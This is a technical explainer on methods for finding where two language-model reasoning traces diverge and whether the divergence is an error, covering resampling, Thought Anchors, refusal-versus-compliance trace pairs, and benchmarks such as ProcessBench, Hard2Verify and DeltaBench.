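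For steps without numbers, a researcher can build approximate states from many traces. The model answers the same prompt several hundred times, and a program cuts the traces into steps and groups steps with the same meaning. Each group becomes a point in a graph, and each trace becomes a path through the graph. Two traces rejoin where their paths meet, and the evidence that they have rejoined is stronger if they stay together for several steps.

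The graph also gives a rough measure of how harmful a divergence is. Suppose that out of 200 traces, 40 discount the pens first and 36 of those reach the right answer, while 30 take off ten dollars and 2 of those do. The first choice looks harmless and the second doesn't. This is only a correlation, though, and traces that pass through the same point may share other features that affect the answer.

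If the program groups any two similar steps, a chain of small differences can put unrelated steps in one group. Requiring every pair in a group to be similar prevents this, and a judge model can decide borderline cases. Embeddings might still group A4 with B3, so the program should also compare their numbers. Two traces can both write "the total is 56" after defining the total differently, so a shared step is weaker evidence of agreement than a shared state.

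### Resampling from both sides of the step

A more direct test is to have the model that wrote the trace continue it many times from just before the divergent step and many times from just after it, then compare how often each set of continuations reaches the correct answer.

Suppose 20 continuations start from trace B's total of 56, and 16 of them end with 50.40. Another 20 start after the sentence that takes off ten dollars, and only 3 end with 50.40. The success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.15, a drop of 0.65. Its standard error is

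√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.12,

so a rough 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.42 to 0.88. The step is clearly harmful, even though the model sometimes recovers from it.

Smaller effects take many more continuations. A researcher needs about 150 on each side for a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 to equal two standard errors. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used 16 continuations per point and found that success tended to fall where the model's hidden states moved away from those of traces with the opposite outcome. With 16 continuations, the difference between two success rates near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18. Sixteen can therefore be enough for averages over many traces, but not to judge a single step.

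Resampling measures whether a step lowers the chance of success, not whether the step is wrong. A mistake that the model almost always corrects causes little or no drop. A valid route can cause a drop if it is harder to complete. Discounting each item, for example, might be harder because it involves more decimals. If the first divergence causes no drop, the researcher can test the next one. In the trace that ends with 51.40, the success rate should stay about the same after the step with the pens and fall after the addition.

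#### Leaving out continuations that repeat the step

Continuations from before the step can contain the same mistake. If the model nearly always takes off ten dollars, the success rate will be low both before and after the step, and the mistake will look harmless. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a filter.

For each sentence S, they generate 100 continuations that keep S and 100 that start just before it, so the model writes a new sentence T in its place. They then leave out the continuations in which T means roughly the same as S. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below the median for all sentence pairs in the data, which is about 0.8. The importance of S is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

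importance(S) = Σₐ p(a | T differs from S) × log [ p(a | T differs from S) / p(a | S) ].

The filter can make the measured drop much larger. Suppose 60 of the 100 continuations from before B3 repeat the ten-dollar mistake, and 9 of those still end correctly. The other 40 calculate the discount properly, and 38 of them end correctly. Filtering out the 60 that repeat the mistake raises the success rate before the step from 47% to 95%. If the rate after B3 is 15%, the measured drop grows from 32 to 80 percentage points.

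However, a cosine filter could discard continuations that avoid the mistake, because "A 10% discount leaves 50.40" closely resembles B3 and may well score above 0.8. Comparing the results as well as the embeddings would prevent this. If the model almost always writes the same thing, the filter can also leave very few continuations, which makes the estimate noisy.

KL divergence is useful for finding any effect on the answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another, but it doesn't show whether the answer improved. To test for harm, a researcher can keep the filter and compare success rates instead.

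#### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or revisited an earlier conclusion changed the final answers more than calculations or recalled facts did.

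When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the trace after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect instead. They explain that a calculation can be necessary for the answer but already determined by an earlier plan, so the model would write it if allowed to continue.

This matters when comparing two traces because a value check skips sentences without a result. If one trace plans to discount each item and the other plans to discount the total, the check misses that difference, which may matter more than the numbers that follow. The sample is small, though, with 20 traces, all for maths problems.

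Testing every sentence takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence requires about 14,400 continuations for an average trace. Alignment can reduce this by narrowing the search to a few divergences. Testing one step with 20 continuations on each side takes at most about 170,000 tokens if the completed traces are of average length.

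#### A correction that depended on one sentence

In a summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar describe a trace in which the model makes an early mistake but still reaches the correct answer. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which wrongly counts the leading zero in 0110, the binary form of the first 6. In sentence 13, it suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually exposes the discrepancy and leads to the correct answer, 19.

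Alignment with a correct reference could report the 20 as the first divergence, and it would look harmless because this trace still reached the correct answer. But when the model wrote something different at sentence 13, it usually failed to recover from the early mistake and ended with a wrong answer. A researcher should therefore check whether a divergence changed the outcome of the trace and, separately, use resampling to test whether it makes failure more likely in general.

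### Comparing with several correct traces

Resampling requires access to the model and can't distinguish a wrong step from a difficult one. Another option is to compare the trace with several correct solutions. The program aligns the trace with the nearest solution, finds the first divergence, and reports it only if none of the other solutions contains the divergent step. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to hidden states by using the smallest distance to any trace with the opposite outcome.

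If the references included both trace A and the trace that discounts each item first, the program would accept either route and still report the ten-dollar discount. The difficulty is collecting enough references to cover the valid routes. If one correct solution in ten takes a particular route, the chance that K independently sampled references all miss it is 0.9ᴷ, which is 35% with ten references and 4% with thirty.

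More references also bring more mistakes, because a reference can reach the correct final answer through wrong steps. If 5% of references contain a certain wrong step, the chance that at least one of thirty contains it is 79%, and the program accepts any step that appears in at least one reference. Requiring two references lowers that chance to 45%, but it also lowers the chance of accepting the rare valid route from 96% to 82%. Checking a smaller set of references by hand may be a better use of time than sampling more.

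A step can also be correct in one solution and wrong in another. Suppose a trace discounts each item, adds the prices to get 50.40, and then writes "Now take 10% off the total". Trace A also takes 10% off the total, so the program might stop flagging the step as a divergence, even though the customer would get the discount twice. The program should accept a step from another reference only if the two traces had reached the same state before it. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' tutor does something similar with a tree of solutions, where the steps it accepts depend on the branch taken so far.

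### Errors followed by a recovery

Long agent runs often contain several errors, and the first isn't always the one that matters. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs by hand. They marked every failure in a run, then identified the critical one, the earliest from which the agent did not recover. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, they marked 295 failures, or nearly seven per run.

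In one run from Who&When, annotators had marked a decisive error, but Barke and colleagues found that the system had recovered from it by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system made up a file or path. An alignment with a successful run could easily stop at the earlier error, and a reader would then try to fix something the system had already handled.

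The annotators decided which failures were unrecoverable by reading how the run went. One run can show that the agent didn't recover, but not that it couldn't have. Restarting the run several times from just after the failure would test whether it could, provided the researcher can restore the environment as well as the text.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the opposite problem, a label that comes too late. They compared the step where each fault first entered the run with Who&When's decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The fault entered before the decisive step in 37 of 88 runs. Across all 95 failed runs they studied, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. A language model did the annotation, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the two studies suggest that the decisive step can fall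 before the failure becomes unrecoverable or after the fault behind it first appears.

In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. Agents may correct themselves more often than this suggests, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and most runs in which a correction worked would have succeeded and been left out.

*AbductionBench* includes a test without that selection. For each of 50 cyberattacks, eight models had to identify the group responsible, naming a suspect after each new batch of evidence. In 78.5% of the 400 attempts, the model named the same group every time. About 326 attempts began with a wrong answer, and only 7 of those ended with the right one. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to a minimum where that wasn't possible, so long reasoning traces may contain more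 successful corrections. Some models may also have lacked the knowledge to identify the group.

In the benchmark's written traces, signs of self-correction seem to be weak evidence of an actual correction. Around the middle of the trace, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty were more common in incorrect traces than in correct ones. The comparison was within each dataset, but harder questions could still cause both more doubt and more errors. A "wait" after a divergence therefore doesn't show that the trace has returned to a valid route, so the researcher has to check the steps that follow.

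Correct and incorrect traces scored almost the same on whether they moved from evidence to hypothesis or the other way round (0.70 and 0.69 on average). They differed more in how much of the evidence they used (0.72 and 0.61). If two traces diverge because one states its hypothesis first, that is little help in telling which is right, but a missing piece of evidence is worth checking. A judge model produced these scores, and the researchers checked its accuracy only informally.

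### When one trace refuses and the other complies

When one trace refuses a request and the other complies, every step in both may be factually and logically sound. Which outcome is better depends on whether the request is actually dangerous or only sounds dangerous. The first divergence can show where the traces begin to treat the request differently, such as where one mentions a safety policy. Resampling can then show whether that step changes the outcome, using the compliance rate instead of the success rate.

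Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested how much the outcome depends on the trace. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model generated five traces per request, then wrote five final responses from each trace. An automatic grader scored the responses from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If every response from one trace scored 0 and every response from another scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the two traces and 0 within each.

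Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, although this model refused most requests anyway. So when traces for the same request lead to different outcomes, something in their text usually explains the difference, and it makes sense to look for where they diverge.

A harmful divergence can be hard to spot, because a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could reach opposite outcomes from very similar openings. Researchers had the model continue each opening 15 times, and two openings for the same request led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because both models had learned from it to associate those openings with different levels of compliance.

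In refusal pairs, openings that lead to opposite outcomes can be similar enough to pass a similarity threshold, and they could also end up at the same point in a graph of grouped steps. The filter in *Thought Anchors* could discard the continuations that lead to the opposite outcome because their first sentences are so similar to the ones they replace. For these pairs, it is safer to resample without a similarity filter and test every sentence near the start, including those the alignment has matched.

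For their sentence-by-sentence tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within a single trace, so the results describe cases where the trace was already known to affect the outcome. They also followed each trace separately instead of aligning refusals with compliant traces, so it is still unknown how often the first divergence occurs at the sentence that determines the outcome.

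## Testing the method against human-labelled first errors

To find out how often a first divergence is also a mistake, a researcher needs traces in which people have marked the first mistake. Daheim and colleagues collected one such set, made up of solutions marked by teachers. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is larger, with 3,400 solutions, and its problems are much harder. They designed it for models that read one solution at a time, but a researcher can also use it to test a method that compares two traces by pairing each solution with a correct one.

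### How experts labelled ProcessBench

The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each collection. Splitting the solutions at blank lines produced steps of very uneven size, so they removed every line break and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they dropped those whose final answer had changed.

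Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution and recorded its index, counting from 0, or −1 if they found no error. Errors included miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions but still told them to check every step. The experts didn't label steps after the first error, because the correctness of those steps is debatable.

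Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth read it, and then a fifth if there were still no three matching answers. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of all solutions, almost all of them for this reason.

| Source | Solutions | Containing an error | First three experts agreed (faulty) | First three experts agreed (correct) |
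|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 207 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 594 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 759 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that the researchers kept. Across all four sources, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of those, or roughly 46% of the solutions before any were discarded. Finding the first error is hard even for mathematicians who have the reference solution. The researchers discarded the hardest cases, so a method will probably do worse on unfiltered traces than on ProcessBench.

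### How the score works

Let a be the share of faulty solutions for which a method gives exactly the marked step, and c the share of correct solutions for which it gives −1. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

The usual F1 score combines precision and recall, so the two aren't comparable despite the shared name. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If a method finds the first error in 70% of faulty solutions but accepts only 20% of correct ones, it scores

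2 × 0.70 × 0.20 / (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.31,

although the plain average of the two is 0.45. Finding every first error would raise the score only to 0.33. Accepting 40% of the correct solutions instead of 20% would raise it to 0.51.

A method that compares two traces can easily have this kind of imbalance. If it never misses a real error but has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each sound step, it correctly locates an error in the fourth step 73% of the time and accepts a correct eight-step solution 43% of the time, for a score of only 0.54. Valid alternative routes have the same effect, because each one can make the method stop at a sound step.

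Plain accuracy can hide a method's failure to find errors. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, measures how often a model and the human annotators identify the same first error or both find none. By that measure, a program that always answered "no error" would score 48% on ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, though its F1 score would be 0.

Zheng and colleagues' results include both kinds of imbalance. On GSM8K, one small Llama model found 44.4% of the first errors but accepted only 6.2% of the correct solutions, for a score of 10.9 out of 100. A small Qwen model accepted every correct solution but found only 15.5% of the errors, and scored 26.8. OpenAI's o1-mini did best of the models tested, averaging 87.9 over the four sources, followed by QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5 and GPT-4o at 61.9. Those models date from 2024, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

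Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, often to compare reward models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over a reward model trained in the same setting, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 2025 reward model trained on far more labelled steps, has the best overall result in its comparison. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version of that model. The 2026 method predicts that the first error is the first step scoring below 0.5. Many alignment procedures use the same rule to declare a divergence.

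### Adding a partner for each solution

To test a pairwise method, the researcher needs a correct trace for every problem, either the reference solution from the original dataset or one that a stronger model writes. The method aligns the correct trace with the labelled solution and reports the first divergence as a step of the labelled solution, since the label refers to those steps. That step is the predicted first error, or the prediction is −1 if the method finds no divergence. If the correct trace contains an inference that the labelled solution lacks, the researcher also needs a rule for turning the gap into a step number, such as taking the next step of the labelled solution.

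The method's threshold has to be chosen on data that isn't used to test it. Zheng and colleagues had to choose a threshold for reward models that score each step. They took the one that worked best on GSM8K and applied it to the other three sources, so only those three were an independent test. Choosing the best threshold for each source separately would have raised one reward model's score on OlympiadBench from 22.9 to 27.1, and its other scores by less.

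Two baselines help interpret the result. The first is a judge model that receives the same partner trace but looks for the error without aligning the two traces. This is the fair comparison because the partner trace gives the method a correct answer to work from, and Daheim and colleagues' models improved considerably with a reference solution alone. The second baseline always predicts the most common first-error position, without reading the text. First errors tend to come early, mostly in steps 0–3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1–5 for the olympiad problems, so a method that raises many false alarms near the start will hit some of the marked steps by luck.

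The pens-and-notebooks example shows what scores well on the test. Each solution in the table is paired with trace A, and the method correctly locates every first divergence.

| Solution | Human label | First divergence | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace B, which takes off ten dollars | 2 | 2 | Right |
| Notebooks first, then pens, total and discount | −1 | None | Right |
| Discounts each item, then adds to get 50.40 | −1 | 0 | Wrong |
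| Discounts each item, then adds to get 51.40 | 2 | 0 | Wrong |

The method gets one of the two faulty solutions and one of the two correct ones right, so it scores 0.50 even though it made no mistake about where the traces diverge. The test measures how well a first divergence predicts a first error, so a low score can come from bad alignment or from problems with many valid routes, and the score alone doesn't show which. Comparing each solution with several correct traces would reduce the effect of multiple valid routes.

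### What the test leaves out

ProcessBench's labels apply to single traces, so they can only show whether the reported step is the first wrong one. Testing whether the method finds the correct point of divergence would require people to read pairs of traces and mark where each pair diverges.

The method can also fail because the partner contains a mistake. Many solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step, so choosing partners by their answers alone isn't safe. If the partner makes the same mistake as the solution, the two don't diverge there. If it makes a different mistake earlier, the method stops at that point and marks a correct step in the solution as the error. Stronger models than the ones Zheng and colleagues used should make fewer such mistakes, but a sample of the partners is still worth reading.

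ProcessBench's solutions are also already split into steps. A method could do well on them and then fail on raw text because its segmenter makes the kinds of error that Banfi and Lee and their colleagues measured. A stricter test would remove the step boundaries, have the method split the text itself, and count a predicted text offset as correct if it falls inside the marked step.

The solutions in ProcessBench are also short. Even the faulty olympiad solutions average fewer than nine steps, whereas a reasoning model's trace can have well over a hundred. Every problem is mathematical, which suits methods that compare numerical results.

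Newer benchmarks apply the same kind of label to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. It counts steps from 1 instead of 0, so a program that counts from 0 would be off by one on every faulty solution, even when it finds the right step. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) has 3,872 traces that answer questions about recordings, with first errors concentrated around the second and third steps. Many of its errors are claims about sounds that aren't in the recording. A partner trace can contradict such a claim, but deciding which trace is right requires the recording.

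### Difficult proofs

Hard2Verify tests whether models can find errors in mathematics where the final answer is little help. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions as sequences of tagged steps. After removing poorly formatted solutions, they had 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of these solutions are proofs or other open-ended answers.

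Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees, labelled every step with the official solutions for reference. Each solution then went through three rounds of review, and the whole process took over 500 hours. This review catches mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement the way ProcessBench does, because someone checking an existing label may be more likely to agree with it than someone labelling the step from scratch.

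The grading is stricter than in ProcessBench. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error, depends on an earlier error, or uses a result without enough justification. By this standard, 42% of the steps are wrong. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but a 36-billion-parameter open-weight judge model accepted it.

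For the first-error task, Pandit and colleagues asked some models directly for the index of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. They also had the models label every step, then took the first one labelled wrong. The first three columns of figures below are for the direct prompt.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | First errors found | Score | Score from labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
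| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| ByteDance Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 30.4% | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Labelling every step helped the strongest models and hurt some of the weaker ones, so both prompts are worth trying with any new judge. Longer reasoning also helped. gpt-oss-20B's score for labelling individual steps rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest, while taking a majority vote over up to 16 short attempts made almost no difference.

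The weak models failed by accepting nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, found almost no errors in these proofs. A pairwise method is more likely to fail by flagging valid steps, since a proof often has several valid routes and the partner will follow only one. Comparing numerical results won't help much with proofs. Missing justifications also matter more than usual, because they count as errors and may appear only as steps that the partner has and the solution lacks.

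The benchmark is so small that modest differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-5's percentages imply 42 fully correct solutions and 158 faulty ones, so the 78.6% has a standard error of about 6 points. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model's drop from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify is too large to be due to chance, even though the model may have been tested on only half of the benchmark. Its percentages fit 18 correct solutions and 82 faulty ones, not 42 and 158.

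### Long traces that correct themselves

*Reasoning Jury* uses Hard2Verify and DeltaBench for its evaluations instead of ProcessBench because the traces in the first two are much longer. DeltaBench, introduced by He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, contains traces in which a model tries something, expresses doubt about it and starts again. Three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, generated its 1,236 traces, which average about 4,400 tokens. Fewer than half are for maths problems, and the rest cover programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning.

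Labelling hundreds of short steps per trace would have been slow, so He and colleagues cut the text at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections that each deal with one subtask. The average trace has 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether each section was useful, whether it contained an error and at which step the error began, and whether it reflected on earlier work. Three people annotated each trace, two reviewed it and five others made spot checks. Some of the data went to more than one group of annotators so that the researchers could compare labels and request revisions if they differed too much. The researchers acknowledge that some subjective bias may remain.

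| Model | F1 for faulty sections | First error found | Any error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.8 | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 36.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4 | 29.9% | 40.8% |

This is the standard F1, which combines precision and recall over the faulty sections, so it isn't comparable to a ProcessBench score. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. Prompted models did worse as the traces grew from about 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000, and this pattern may hold for newer models too. Reward models, which score the sections in sequence, were steadier but scored lower overall.

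For a pairwise method, useless sections may be a bigger problem than length. The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning useless for reaching the answer, and about two thirds of the reflections didn't help either. The other trace will usually lack the same detours, so they will appear as gaps in the alignment. A method that counts every gap as a divergence would stop at the first detour, which may be well before the first error.

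DeltaBench is a weaker test of false alarms on correct traces because He et al. used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors. They did this because annotation cost about $15 per trace. Researchers who use DeltaBench should add long traces that people have checked and found to be correct.

### Planting errors at a known step

Human labels are expensive, and experts often disagree about them. The alternative is to start with a correct trace and put an error into a chosen step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,995 traces in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*. They trained a model to write solutions and label each step with the kind of reasoning it uses, such as breaking the problem into parts or drawing a conclusion. They kept a solution only if its final answer was right and GPT-4o judged every step correct. GPT-4o then rewrote the solution to include one of 20 types of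 error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each rewritten solution looked plausible but contained an error of the intended type, and it accepted 92.7% of them. Three volunteers applied the same criteria to a random tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time on average. The criteria cover whether an error is present and what type it is, but not whether it begins at the recorded step. That is the most important detail to check in a test of location, and GPT-4o could have changed an earlier step by accident.

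Planted errors let the researcher control where in the trace an error occurs. In Li and colleagues' data, errors in restating the problem begin at step 1.5 on average, and errors in combining results begin at step 7.2. If a method finds the early errors more often than the late ones, accumulated false alarms are a likely cause, although the two groups also differ in the type of error.

This construction also pairs every faulty trace with the correct version it came from, but that pair is far too easy a test. If GPT-4o left the steps before the error unchanged, a text diff would find the right place. The comparison trace should be an independently written solution, or at least a thorough rewording of the original. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make on their own, which is why Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors.

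A planted-error test also needs unmodified traces, or a method that always reports a divergence will look good. The medical test set in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* has 225 traces with a planted error and 225 unmodified ones, and uses the same score as ProcessBench. A researcher could build a similar set for pairs by giving the corrupted and unmodified versions of each trace the same partner. If the partner takes the same route, the method should report the planted step for the corrupted version and no divergence for the unmodified one.

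### Copies that should not change the result

Some tests need no error labels. In the simplest, a model rewords every step of a trace, and the method compares the copy with the original. The two never truly diverge, so any divergence the method reports is a false positive. To make the test harder, the researcher can also swap steps that don't use each other's results, such as those that calculate the prices of the pens and the notebooks.

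The copies need checking, because a model may change the content as well as the wording. Zheng and colleagues' model altered a few solutions when asked only to insert line breaks, and rewording gives a model many more chances to introduce changes. A program can confirm that all the numbers are still there, but someone has to read a sample to catch changed negations and conditions. The number of copies also matters, because a method that raises no false alarms on 100 copies could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%.

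A researcher can also test the method by running it on many pairs of traces, then splitting one trace in each pair into steps by a second rule and running it again. The test counts how often the reported offset stays on the same claim.

A method can pass this test and still report the wrong location. In the pens-and-notebooks example, Needleman-Wunsch would probably wrongly report the price of the pens as the first divergence, whether or not the segmenter splits B2. A method that never reports a divergence would pass every test in this group. To catch such a method, the researcher can plant an error in some of the reworded copies. This also removes the shared wording that makes ordinary planted errors too easy to find.

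### Exact matches and near misses

ProcessBench gives no credit for a prediction that is one step off. This is strict, since three experts often disagree at first about where the first error is, and a mistake can begin in one sentence and become explicit in the next. When GPT-5 labelled every step of the Hard2Verify solutions, it marked at least one step as wrong in 93.7% of the faulty ones, but the first step it marked was the true first error in only about 68%. So in roughly a quarter of the faulty solutions, it detected an error but misplaced the first one.

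A more lenient rule accepts any prediction within one step of the label. It suits long traces better than short ones. GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench have about five steps. If the error is in the middle step of five, the rule accepts three of them, so a random guess would succeed 60% of the time. Scoring by larger units is also lenient, though less obviously, because a prediction that names the right section of a DeltaBench trace can still be several steps away from the error.

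He and colleagues also let a reward model name several candidates. Their measure, HitRate@k, takes the k sections with the lowest scores and counts how many are faulty. If E is the set of faulty sections and Sₖ the set of candidates,

HitRate@k = |Sₖ ∩ E| / min(k, |E|).

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, this was 49% with one candidate, 69% with three and 83% with five. A Llama reward model trained on data from DeepSeek got only 13% with one candidate but 70% with five, so the gap between the two shrank from 36 percentage points to 13. This is partly because a trace with five sections or fewer gets full marks with five candidates, whatever scores the model gives them. The measure also gives credit for any faulty section, even one long after the first error.

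Reporting the first error slightly too late is worse than reporting it slightly too early. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a model looks for the first error in its own failed solution, goes back to just before that step and tries again. These attempts succeeded nearly twice as often when the text the model kept was free of errors. If the reported step is too early, the model only has to redo some correct work, but if it is too late, the mistake stays in the text. Similarly, someone who starts reading a trace at a divergence reported too late will take the wrong value as given.

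A researcher should publish the exact-match score together with the shares of faulty solutions in which the prediction was too early, too late or absent. Early predictions come from false divergences, including valid alternative routes, and a more lenient threshold or more partner traces may help. Late and absent predictions come from missed divergences, so a better comparison of steps is needed. If nearly all the predictions are exactly one step early, the most likely cause is a difference in conventions, such as counting from 0 instead of 1 or reporting the last shared step instead of the first different one.
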